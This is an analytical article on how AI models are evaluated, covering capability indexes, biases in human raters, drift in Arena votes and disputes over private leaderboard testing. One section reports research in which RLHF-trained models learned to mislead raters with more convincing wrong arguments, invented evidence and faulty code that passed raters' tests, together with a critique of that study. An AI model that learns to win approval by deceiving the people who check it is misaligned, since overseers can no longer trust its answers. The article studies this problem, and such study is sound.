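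Epoch also publishes separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. A programmer who consulted only the overall index would have picked the model with the lower software engineering score. Epoch acknowledges that a single number oversimplifies and that the index has most of the faults of its benchmarks, including the risk that developers train for them. Models with equal scores on the index can also perform differently on real work.

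### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one component captures so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only raise that ability, which improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities and improving one does nothing for the others, but developers pay to improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

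AI history has examples of both. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary text from the web and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks. Epoch treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on training data for particular industries, though this training might also improve other abilities.

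Psychologists have had the same argument about people. Krakauer recalls Godfrey Thomson's 1916 theory that test scores correlate positively because the tests draw on overlapping sets of small abilities. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills of equal importance, and each test uses a random 70 of them. Two tests will share about 49 skills, which gives a correlation of 49/70, or 0.70. That is close to the figures for language models, even though the example assumes no general ability.

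Testing models on something developers had never trained for could help to decide between the explanations. If the models still ranked in the usual order, that would favour the view that one general ability underlies the scores. Epoch notes that this is hard to test because people outside the laboratories don't know what a model has seen in training, and because benchmarks on which the best models fail attract more attention than those on which they do as expected.

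Haznitrama and colleagues came close to such a test. They gave up to ten models three tasks from neuropsychology, in text and as images. One task was Raven's matrices, a puzzle in which a person works out the missing shape in a grid. Scores on the image version had almost no correlation (0.09) with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, but with so few models, the true correlation could be quite strong in either direction. The average over all three tasks had a correlation of 0.86 with the standard benchmarks. The image puzzle result is a reason to look for more tests of this kind, but it can't show whether benchmark scores share one general factor.

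### What follows from a general factor

A general factor justifies some inferences from one score. If one model scores far above another on an ordinary text benchmark, it will probably also score higher on another such benchmark, even one nobody has run yet. The inference is safer with several tests. In the range-restriction example, averaging five tests with independent noise raises the correlation with general ability from 0.80 to 0.95 for all models, and from 0.32 to 0.60 for frontier models. So even five tests leave considerable doubt about which of two frontier models is better.

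The same evidence makes it harder to say what a particular benchmark measures. A high score on a reasoning test may show only that a model is good at benchmarks in general. That would also explain why Desai and colleagues could not tell reasoning benchmarks from knowledge benchmarks by their rankings of models.

A correlation also reflects how the models compare with each other, not how good they are. Suppose the best model in a group completes only 5% of a set of legal tasks, and the models rank in the same order on these tasks as they do in mathematics. The rank correlation between law and mathematics would be perfect, but all of the models would be too poor at legal work for a law firm to use.

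The general factor summarizes the scores that particular models got on particular tests, so a different sample of models or tests gives a different factor. It is not something inside the models that produces those scores. A developer who trains a model on questions like those in GSM8K can raise its GSM8K score without improving its performance on law or coding. The model's score on the general factor would still rise slightly, because researchers calculate the factor partly from GSM8K scores.

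## Controlled experiments on human raters

Correlations between existing scores can't establish what causes those scores. Researchers can test the causes of human ratings more directly by changing one thing about the answers, the raters or the question and checking whether the ratings change. The best-known experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and used models that are now old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current chatbots. But the experiments tested people as well as models, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 have supported or limited their conclusions.

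### Which errors lower an overall score

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and sets of how-to instructions, some written by people and the rest by four language models. Crowdworkers from Prolific checked every text for ten types of error: harmful content, poor grammar or spelling, acting like a person, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, wrong format, irrelevance, factual error, misrepresenting the request, and self-contradiction. A separate group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5, by whatever standards they thought important.

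A regression then estimated how much each of the ten types of error lowered the overall score. Six had a measurable effect. Refusals lowered the score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. The other four types were very rare in these texts, so the result doesn't mean that people are indifferent to harmful content.

Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Some pairs included a decoy, a text that the same model had written for a different request, and raters scored the decoy lower more than 97% of the time. But they also reported more factual errors and contradictions in the decoys, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. A correct soup recipe, for example, should have counted as correct even if the request was about changing a tyre. Raters seem to have formed a low opinion of the decoys and then marked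 them down on everything, which psychologists call the halo effect.

### Confident wording

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues generated 1,500 texts, using hidden instructions to vary the style. Some instructions told the model to write authoritatively and persuasively, others to sound cautious and uncertain, and others to use complex or simple language. Crowdworkers again looked for errors. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table shows the share of texts, excluding refusals, in which the crowdworkers and the researchers each found a factual error.

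| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the most factual errors in the cautious texts and the fewest in the assertive ones, the reverse of the actual order. They reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious texts, but less than a tenth as many in assertive ones. Misrepresentations of the request showed a similar pattern. Complex language had no comparable effect on how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

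The exact size of the effect is uncertain. If the researchers spread their 300 texts evenly over the five conditions, each percentage is based on at most about 60 texts, so 24.6% is roughly 14 texts and 12.5% is six or seven. They were also testing their own hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their ratings aren't strictly unbiased. The instructions changed content as well as tone, since cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. That explains why cautious texts had fewer errors, but not why crowdworkers reported more errors in them.

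Assertive texts also received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. The correlation can't show whether confidence raised the scores or better texts sounded more confident.

### When an average reverses a preference

Even a rater who judges every text correctly can produce a misleading average. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) proved this for whole-number ratings, such as 1 to 5. Suppose a reader values each story somewhere between 0 and 5 and rounds up to give a rating. She values every story by system X at 3.0, so X averages 3. She values half the stories by system Y at 2.1 and half at 3.1, and rates them 3 and 4. Y therefore averages 3.5 and beats X, although she values its stories at only 2.6 on average.

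Rounding reverses the order whenever it favors one system by more than the other's true lead. Here rounding adds 0.9 to Y's average and nothing to X's, while X's true lead is 0.4. Rounding to the nearest whole number would not prevent this. If X's stories were all worth 3.4 and Y's were worth 2.6 or 3.6, the ratings would again average 3 and 3.5, though the true averages are 3.4 and 3.1.

This can happen only when the systems are less than a point apart, as a new model and its predecessor often are, and rounding favours one of them. If both write stories of widely varying quality, each gains about the same amount from rounding, and their order usually stays the same.

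Pairwise votes avoid rounding but don't record how much each choice matters. An assistant that wrote slightly better emails than its rival nine times out of ten, but insulted the client in the tenth, would win 90% of the votes.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore propose asking people about the systems instead of about each text. Each person reads several texts from both systems and then states the percentage chance that one is the better writer. The researchers average these figures across people and test whether the result differs from 50%. They tried this with 90 crowdworkers, who read five stories from each of four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 and five by human writers. Based on earlier research, they expected people to prefer each larger model to the next smaller one. They also expected people to prefer human stories to those of the smallest model, ada, but to have no preference between human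 stories and those of the largest, davinci.

| Comparison | Stated chance that the first is better | First system's lead in average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ada and human writers | 42% | −0.82 |
| Babbage and ada | 69% | 0.64 |
| Curie and babbage | 63% | 0.32 (not significant) |
| Davinci and curie | 58% | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Human writers and davinci | 54% (not significant) | −0.39 |

By the paper's count, the new method recovered all five expected preferences and the ratings only two, but that count uses a lenient 10% threshold for statistical significance. At the more usual 5%, the new method drops to four because it loses its result for ada and human writers, and the ratings rise to three because they no longer show a preference for davinci over human writers. The ratings also put the four models in the expected order, though two of the gaps were not significant. The experiment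 therefore gives the new method some support, but it doesn't show that rounding caused the ratings' weaker results. The method also measures only how sure people are that one system is better, not how much better it is.

### Training a model to win approval

Developers use human ratings to improve models as well as to compare them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will approve of. They then adjust the language model until it gives answers that the reward model predicts people will like. If raters tend to miss certain errors, this training could teach the language model to make those errors.

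Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, the model wrote a short program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and no rater knew whether an answer came from before or after the training.

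Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models' accuracy hardly improved. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, raters accepted more of the wrong answers. On the reading task, the share they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one based on Arena votes. On the programming task, where the reward was passing the two simplest tests, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Raters used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they hadn't become lazier. The wrong arguments had become more consistent and their invented evidence more convincing. The faulty programs were harder to read, and more of them passed the tests that raters wrote.

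Researchers dispute whether ordinary RLHF has this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found that training on the reading task had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model did not receive the passage, so it could reward plausibility but not correctness. After they restored the passages, switched to a newer model and made a few smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% instead of leaving it near 50%. They reran only the version based on Arena votes and did not repeat the tests with people. They also found some cut-off text in the programming task, but would be surprised if it explained most of that result.

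In a reply published with the critique in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say that smaller companies often shorten texts in this way, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters have no time to check long documents either. The critics are more convincing about ordinary training, since a developer who gives both models the full text may well get a more accurate model. But their objections do not undo the finding that raters with the same time and incentives accepted many more persuasive wrong answers, whatever produced those answers.

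### Raters who do not notice a changed answer

A vote is poor evidence of a preference if the voter barely had one. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how attached raters are to their choices by adapting a psychology experiment on "choice blindness". In the original, researchers secretly swapped the photograph of a face that a person had just chosen, and most people didn't notice. Wu asked 50 people on Prolific to pick the better of two chatbot answers in each of 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen and asked them to explain why they chose it.

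Raters failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 raters reported none. One rater had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but when shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, praised it as specific and accurate.

These raters may still have had reasons for their choices. Some of their explanations matched the answer they had originally picked, and in all, 40% of the raters showed some awareness of the swaps. Nine described the trick in a final questionnaire but had not objected to any swap at the time, so some people probably noticed and said nothing. The page also showed only one answer, so raters could not compare it with the other. They agreed with the dataset's existing preferences only 56.1% of the time, which suggests that many of the choices may have been close. Wu did not ask anyone to choose again, so the experiment doesn't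 show how often a second vote would differ from the first.

Ghafouri and colleagues come closer to that question, although most of their work reanalyses old ratings. In one case, the same person rated two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls. The requests had the same meaning but different wording, and the person scored one 100 for harm and the other 0. When the researchers left out the less consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They don't know whether a model trained on the remaining ratings would be better. They also ran a small survey that changed only the surface wording of prompts, and about 13% of people gave inconsistent scores.

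### From the laboratory to public votes

The experimenters chose which texts sounded confident and which model received the training, so they have good evidence that these changes affected the ratings. It is harder to say how much the same causes affect a public leaderboard. As with faulty benchmark questions, the bias distorts the ranking only if it affects some models more than others, for instance when one model sounds surer than another without being more accurate.

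Confident wording could sway Arena's public votes less or more than it swayed raters in the experiments. Arena's visitors ask their own questions, may already know something about the subject, and have no three-minute limit. But nobody pays them to check facts, whereas Hosking and colleagues told their raters to use Google or Wikipedia and paid them a median of more than £13 an hour. Arena's voters made mistakes in mathematics contests, but nobody knows how often confident wording was the reason.

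### Expert raters

Hiring experts seems an obvious remedy, and their ratings do often differ from crowdworkers'. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) uses a set of summaries that both groups had rated. A model judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ratings but only 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the model judge's scores did. Expert ratings depended on which system had written the summary, while crowd ratings depended mainly on which article it summarised, so the crowd ratings were nearly useless for choosing a summarisation system. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) adds that crowdworkers' scores did not distinguish between four criteria, including coherence and relevance, and did not follow the experts' scores on any of them.

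Asking people whether they are experts is not a reliable way to find experts. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people had to work out whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. Crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English got 68.5% right, and other crowdworkers got 69.0%. Local students who helped to pilot the study got 80.8%, although English was not their first language. The self-described experts probably did no better than other crowdworkers because Prolific's question about expertise didn't make clear that it meant linguistics.

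It is less obvious that experts should overrule other raters on matters of feeling. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared experts with crowdworkers on 21 aspects of empathy in supportive messages. Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings on 18 of them, and the median chance-corrected agreement between the two groups was 0.33. Experts are the better judges of whether a message follows a theory of good counselling, but the crowd's ratings may be more valid for judging whether an ordinary person would feel comforted.

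Experts also disagree with each other. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rating emotional support agreed well on how soothing a reply was (0.80) but much less on how far it endorsed what the person had said (0.40). Lay raters agreed far less on both (0.27 and 0.08), though the study used a different statistic for them. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that researchers should study such disagreement among experts rather than simply remove it from the data.

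### Better instructions and more time

Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that good methods remove much of the noise in ratings. They recommend training, a pilot study, clear instructions and short sessions. The experimenters had already taken many of these precautions. Hosking and colleagues defined each type of error and included attention checks, and Wen and colleagues trained their raters on practice examples, but attentive raters still missed errors. Researchers also cannot easily screen out unreliable raters in advance, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, politics and personality explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

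Giving raters more time works better. The answer key for the reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so careful readers can judge those questions. The raters had three minutes to search a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which is too long for most people to read properly in that time.

Changing the task can also help. Elangovan and colleagues suggest splitting a text into separate facts and asking raters to check each one, instead of asking them to rate the whole text's accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5. Raters are then less likely to miss an error because the text is fluent. In a sample of 19 papers from leading medical journals, they found that 9 had used such scales to judge whether a model's answers were correct or complete. Checking individual facts doesn't show whether the whole text is coherent, so raters still need to judge that separately.

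A checklist also affects how raters score overall quality. In an experiment by Hosking and colleagues, overall scores followed the listed errors more closely among raters who looked for those errors first than among raters who saw no list. This is useful if the list contains what matters to users, but it makes the score depend more on the priorities of whoever wrote the list.

Strict rules can even make ratings less valid while making them more reliable. Kraus and Kroll recall a project at the University of California, Los Angeles, that sorted television programmes by violence. The researchers wrote rules that got raters to agree, as intended, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a show of domestic mishaps, in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Kraus and Kroll would keep strict rules for tasks with one right answer, such as counting how often a name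 appears in a document. For a question like whether a remark is sexist, they would sample raters from the people the system is meant to serve and report how their answers split.

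## What public votes show about the voters

The votes Arena has released show how people judge models when no experimenter has picked the voters or told them what to judge. These voters are an unusual group, though, because they like comparing chatbots enough to do it without pay.

### Voters became harder to please

People often complain that a chatbot has got worse. Sometimes they are right, because companies update models without changing their names. But people may also come to expect more after using better models. Chen and colleagues separated the two explanations by studying only votes on models that did not change. These were either dated versions that a company had published as fixed, such as OpenAI's gpt-4-0613, or models whose parameters anyone can download. They excluded 23 names that could refer to different versions at different times, which left 1,260,967 blind votes on 2,231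 pairs of models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose over time by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The share averaged 17.1% overall. A typical pair was on the site for only about two months, so the monthly figure combines many short, overlapping comparisons. Among the few pairs with a record of at least six months, the rise was slower, at 1.10 points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in mid-2023 and at least 50 in 2024, and the share rose in every one of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

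Voters' choices between the two answers changed much less. When voters picked a winner and the models' scores differed by at least 20 points, they picked the higher-rated model 66.7% of the time. That share fell during the first months of the data, when there were few votes and few models, but it levelled off in December 2023 and showed no trend from January to August 2024. Within the margin of error, it could have changed by up to 1.9 points in either direction over those eight months, while "both are bad" rose by about 14 points. Voters still agreed on which model was better about as often as before, but more of them thought neither answer was good enough.

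This drift hardly affects the ranking. When Chen and colleagues calculated scores from decided votes alone, the results had a correlation of 0.999 with scores that also counted ties and "both are bad" votes.

### Other possible causes

Harder questions, a redesigned voting page, or a change in how a company runs a model could each produce the same pattern. LMSYS had used a language model to tag each prompt for features such as problem-solving, so Chen and colleagues could look at easy prompts separately. They also checked whether a model's answers had become longer or shorter, because a new hidden instruction or length limit would usually change their length. To account for redesigns of the voting page, they used the public record of 56 changes to its code and measured the trend only within the periods between those changes.

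| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad", in points |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| Easy English prompts with a single exchange | 1.30 |
| Models with stable answer length | 1.16 |
| Within periods between page changes | 1.03 |
| Same voter, over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Same voter and same pair, over a month apart | 2.30 |
| Each voter's first vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

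The evidence about prompts is the weakest. The released data contain no prompt text, and a tag records whether a question needs problem-solving but not how much. People may have learned to ask more demanding questions as the models improved, and the tags would show only part of that change.

The last three rows deal with changes in the crowd. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. This suggests that the votes did not become harsher only because sceptics gradually replaced enthusiasts, which could have happened without anyone's standards changing. However, the data identify voters by network address, so one "voter" may be a whole office or university, and one person may count as several. Because newcomers were harsher, turnover among people sharing an address could account for some of the rise in harshness that seems to come from individuals.

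The votes also can't show whether people came to expect better answers or read them more carefully and noticed more faults. Voters were no harsher just after seeing a strong model, which fits a slow change in expectations better than a brief reaction to the contrast with that model. The data end in August 2024, before Arena collected most of its votes, so standards may have risen further or levelled off since then.

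### Unchanged models as a reference

Models improved a great deal between May 2023 and August 2024. A model from Arena's contests in the later month would be expected to score about 78% against one from the earlier month. Yet voters called both answers bad in 19.4% of all contests in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, so that percentage alone doesn't show the improvement.

Chen and colleagues corrected for the drift by using other unchanged models as a reference. Suppose the share of "both are bad" votes rises from 15% to 21% in one model's contests, and by 5 points in contests between other unchanged models. Only one point of the first rise could then be due to the model itself. Of the 18 models with many votes that they checked this way, 17 seemed to be getting worse before the correction. The average rise across the 18 was 1.40 points a month before the correction and 0.19 points after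 it.

The correction removes anything that affects all the models, including harder questions, so its success isn't further evidence that voters became pickier. It does give platforms a practical way to compare absolute verdicts from different months. Asking people to judge the same saved answers again each month would be stricter, because the questions would stay the same too.

A developer who trains a model on old labels faces the same problem, since an answer that raters accepted in 2023 might have failed in 2024. But a company that wants to know whether its customers are currently satisfied needs the uncorrected figure, because a customer with higher standards really is less satisfied.

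### How few votes can decide first place

Voters' comparisons were stable on average, but first place can depend on very few of them. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, searched 57,477 Arena votes for the ones whose removal would change the ranking most. Dropping two votes put one preview version of GPT-4 ahead of another. The version that moved up had lost those two votes to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th.

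Upsets matter so much because the Bradley-Terry model weights each vote by the difference between the result and the predicted chance of winning. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a win pulls its score up with a weight of 0.05 and a loss pulls it down with a weight of 0.95, so one upset cancels out 19 expected wins. An upset can happen without anyone voting in bad faith, since a voter may simply have preferred the weaker model's answer that time.

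Two votes is the worst case. When Huang and colleagues dropped 1% of the votes at random, or about 575, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. The top two models were so close that almost any change in the votes could have swapped them. Dropping 17 of 109,892 NBA games, chosen by the same method, changed the top team, even though the results of those games aren't in dispute. On MT-bench, where experts judged six models on 80 prepared questions, changing the leader took dropping 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues think the experts and the questions probably explain the difference, but the six models may also have been further apart.

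Oyarhoseini and colleagues had to drop five votes to change first place in the same Arena data, so these searches don't always find the smallest number. They also used a stricter test, in which the model that moves up must lead by more than the margins of error. Passing this test took about 13 times as many changes on average across several datasets. A few votes can swap two nearly equal models, but creating a clear new leader takes many more. The live leaderboard uses far more votes than this dataset, and outsiders can't repeat the test on votes that Arena hasn't released.

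### What confidence intervals cover

When Huang and colleagues let models with overlapping confidence intervals share a rank, as Arena does, they had to drop 29 votes to change which models shared first place. A confidence interval estimates how much a score would vary if Arena collected another random set of votes from the same population. It doesn't show whether the result depends on a few unusual votes in the set Arena already has.

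The usual confidence intervals also assume that votes are independent, but the most active 1% of network addresses cast 22% of the votes that Chen and colleagues studied. Suppose two models split 10,000 votes about evenly. If every vote comes from a different person, the margin of error is about 1 percentage point. If 100 people cast 100 votes each, and each person always votes for the same model, there are only 100 independent opinions and the margin is about 10 points. Real voters fall between these extremes. Votes cast in the same week also tend to be correlated. When Chen and colleagues allowed for this, the margin of error on their monthly trend became about two and a half times as wide.

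Even an interval that handled all this correctly would describe only the kind of people who vote on Arena.

### How much Arena's voters differ

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, made a separate ranking for each of 115 Arena users who had voted at least 25 times. The average correlation between these rankings and the overall ranking was only 0.04 using Bradley-Terry scores and 0.43 using Elo ratings. They conclude that the public leaderboard is misleading for most users.

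Gârbacea and colleagues have too little data per user to support that conclusion. Users wrote an average of 59 different prompts each, so a typical user saw each of the 20 models about six times. That is too few to rank the models reliably, even for a user with perfectly average tastes, and they did not calculate how low the correlation would be for such a user. Both correlations come from the same votes, so the gap between them reflects the scoring method, not the users.

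In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) used 128,317 votes on English prompts from mid-2024 and mid-2025 to estimate how voters' tastes vary. A language model scored the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers recorded features such as length, tables and emoji. They then estimated how much accuracy and each feature mattered to the average voter, and how much that differed between voters.

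Accuracy mattered most to voters, but mainly when an answer was bad. The average voter would choose an answer that scored 7 for accuracy over a similar one that scored 3 about 73% of the time, but would choose a perfect answer over one that scored 7 only 57% of the time. Voters were divided about style. The average voter slightly preferred an answer with a table, but 42% preferred the same answer without one, and 46% disliked emoji.

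Fradkin and colleagues then simulated 1,000 users with these varied tastes and had them choose among ten models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model for the average user, but some other model was best for 53% of users. If a service generated answers from all ten models and showed each user the one that best matched their own tastes, users would prefer that answer to Gemini's 65% of the time. If the service instead picked the answer that best matched the average user's tastes, they would prefer it to Gemini's 54% of the time.

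Much of the gain comes from having ten answers to choose from. The best of ten answers from Gemini alone would win 61% of the time against a single Gemini answer. A service that picked one model for each user in advance, based on 40 of that user's past choices, would win only 53%. Gemini won 68% when told what the user likes, but much of that gain came from adding links, which count in an answer's favor in the simulation whether or not they work.

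All these percentages are predictions, and nobody voted on the results. The study also treats every vote as if it came from a different person. Someone who wants a short answer on Monday and a detailed one on Tuesday would look like two people with opposite tastes, even after the researchers adjust for the kind of prompt. If many voters vary like this, the study overstates how often people would be better off with their own choice of model.

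### Asking a broader range of people

Other researchers recruit raters instead of relying on volunteers. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 models and rate the answers. They encouraged participants to discuss their values and controversial subjects. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, while Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because rankings from samples of 100 people were very noisy.

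OpenAI's models did worse in this study than on Arena. The difference may come from who took part, but it may also arise because Arena's visitors ask more about practical tasks such as coding, or because Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep their answers to about 50 words. In their US sample, the most popular model would be a person's first choice out of four only 45% of the time, compared with 25% for a model picked at random. They take this as a sign that no single model will satisfy everyone. But people with identical tastes could also produce a figure below 50% if the model giving the best answer varied from one question to the next.

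Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, used a sample of 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. They work for Prolific, which recruited the participants. They balanced the sample by age, ethnicity and politics, and adjusted the results to match census figures. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans under 35 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Many of the lower-ranked models were nearly tied, so chance explains some of the movement. But chance would affect all three groupings, so the larger differences by age are probably real.

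Despite these differences, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. So a single ranking can identify the leader correctly and still be a poor guide to how a particular group would rank the other models. It can also hide how little people know about some qualities. When Petrova and colleagues asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the answers were ties, compared with 10% when they asked which model was better overall.

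Balancing a sample by age or ethnicity doesn't account for every difference in taste. *HumT DumT* (2025) reports that participants in the PRISM study tended to prefer answers that sounded slightly less human, and that this preference was not significantly related to race, gender, age or familiarity with language models. If Arena attracts people with an unusual taste of this kind, giving more weight to its older or female voters won't correct for it.

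### Answers that nobody could vote for

Even a representative crowd can choose only between the answers it sees. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, participants chose between answers that the researchers had prepared to reflect different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models, whose English answers nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression. These answers matched only 41% of the participants' preferences. Each participant answered 20 questions, so some of the variation among people is chance, but the models' answers covered a much narrower range than the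 participants' preferences.

Suppose a religious woman asks for comfort after a death, and two models give her secular advice. If she votes for the gentler reply, her vote raises that model's score but doesn't show that she would have preferred a prayer. If she presses "both are bad", the site records that she was dissatisfied but not what was missing.

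## Private testing, manipulation and models tuned to please

Developers decide which models Arena's voters see, and a high place on the leaderboard brings them customers and publicity, so they have reason to choose and train models to win votes. Under Goodhart's law, the score would then become a worse guide to quality. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined whether this had happened. They combined records of about 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, an AI company whose own models compete on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of those models seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

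### Private variants

Arena's published votes leave out tests of unreleased models. To find these tests, Singh and colleagues used a program to collect 5,864 contests from the site between January and March 2025. The program asked the anonymous models who had trained them, a question that makes Arena discard the vote. The replies pointed to 27 unreleased models from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon, but none from a university. Meta had another 16 in the separate ranking for questions about images. Models sometimes name the wrong maker. Meta's count was also probably higher than usual because it was about to release its Llama 4 models. The scale still surprised Willison, who already knew that companies previewed models on Arena.

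A developer that tests many variants can release the one with the best score and never publish the others. Singh and colleagues describe this as an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. Arena, then called LMArena, rejected the charge in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any developer could test as many variants as the system had room for, and that large laboratories tested more because they built more. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI, although several of Cohere's were part of Singh and colleagues' study.

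Arena also pointed out that its policy on testing had been public since March 2024. In that policy, LMSYS (2024) promised to publish parts of its process, including how it selected models. But Arena promised in its reply that a future version would "explicitly state" that all developers may test multiple variants, which suggests that earlier versions had not. A company could have read the policy without learning that its rivals were testing dozens of models at once.

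### The best of 27

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants, each with a true score of 1,300. Each measured score has a standard error of 10 points, roughly what 1,200 decided votes against well-matched opponents would give. By chance, some variants will score around 1,290 and others around 1,310. The highest of 27 draws from a bell curve averages about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring variant will score about 1,320. If the developer publishes only that score, it will overstate the model's true score by about 20 points, even though each measurement was unbiased.

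| Equally good variants tested | Average overstatement of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

Votes cast after the developer has chosen don't have this bias. Adding 2,000 new votes to the original 1,200 reduces the overstatement from 20 points to about 7.5.

Singh and colleagues first published a simulation with a gain of about 100 points. Arena objected that they had drawn the scores from a bell curve whose width they chose, so the result depended on that choice and not on anything Arena did. Arena's own simulation, which started from real votes, gave a gain of about 11 points for the best of 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 decided votes the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 should look about 14 points too good, or somewhat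 less if many votes are ties. The revised paper gives about 50 points for 20 variants in its main text, though a summary box still gives about 100 points for 10.

Gains that large require variants that really differ. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes such gains from luck and accepts them as legitimate, on the grounds that a benchmark should help developers find their best model. New votes would confirm the winning variant's lead, since voters do prefer it. If the variant is also more accurate or more useful, Arena has helped its developer find a better model. But if it only suits the taste of Arena's visitors, its score is a less valid measure of quality, and more votes from the same visitors won't reveal that.

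Singh and colleagues tested both cases on the live site. Two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer can still gain from noise by publishing the better of two scores. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. Chance alone would seldom produce a 38-point gap with intervals of that width, so voters probably preferred one version.

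### Who receives the votes

Each contest also gives the developers a real user's question and often the verdict on their model's answer. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%. Another 29.7% went to 83 models whose parameters anyone can download, and 8.9% to 41 models that are more fully open source.

Arena countered that open models accounted for 40.9% of contests, not 8.8%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because the lower figure leaves out downloadable models such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The revised paper's two groups of open models add up to 38.6%.

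The site also showed some models far more often than others. The most frequently shown model from Google or OpenAI appeared, on its busiest day, in 34% of the contests that Singh and colleagues collected, compared with 3.3% for the start-up Reka. These are maximums taken over many days of small samples, so they overstate the usual rates for the same reason that the best of 27 scores is too high, but the gap is still too wide to be chance. Arena said that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. It weights the votes to correct for this, so frequent appearances don't raise a model's score directly, but they do give its developer more data.

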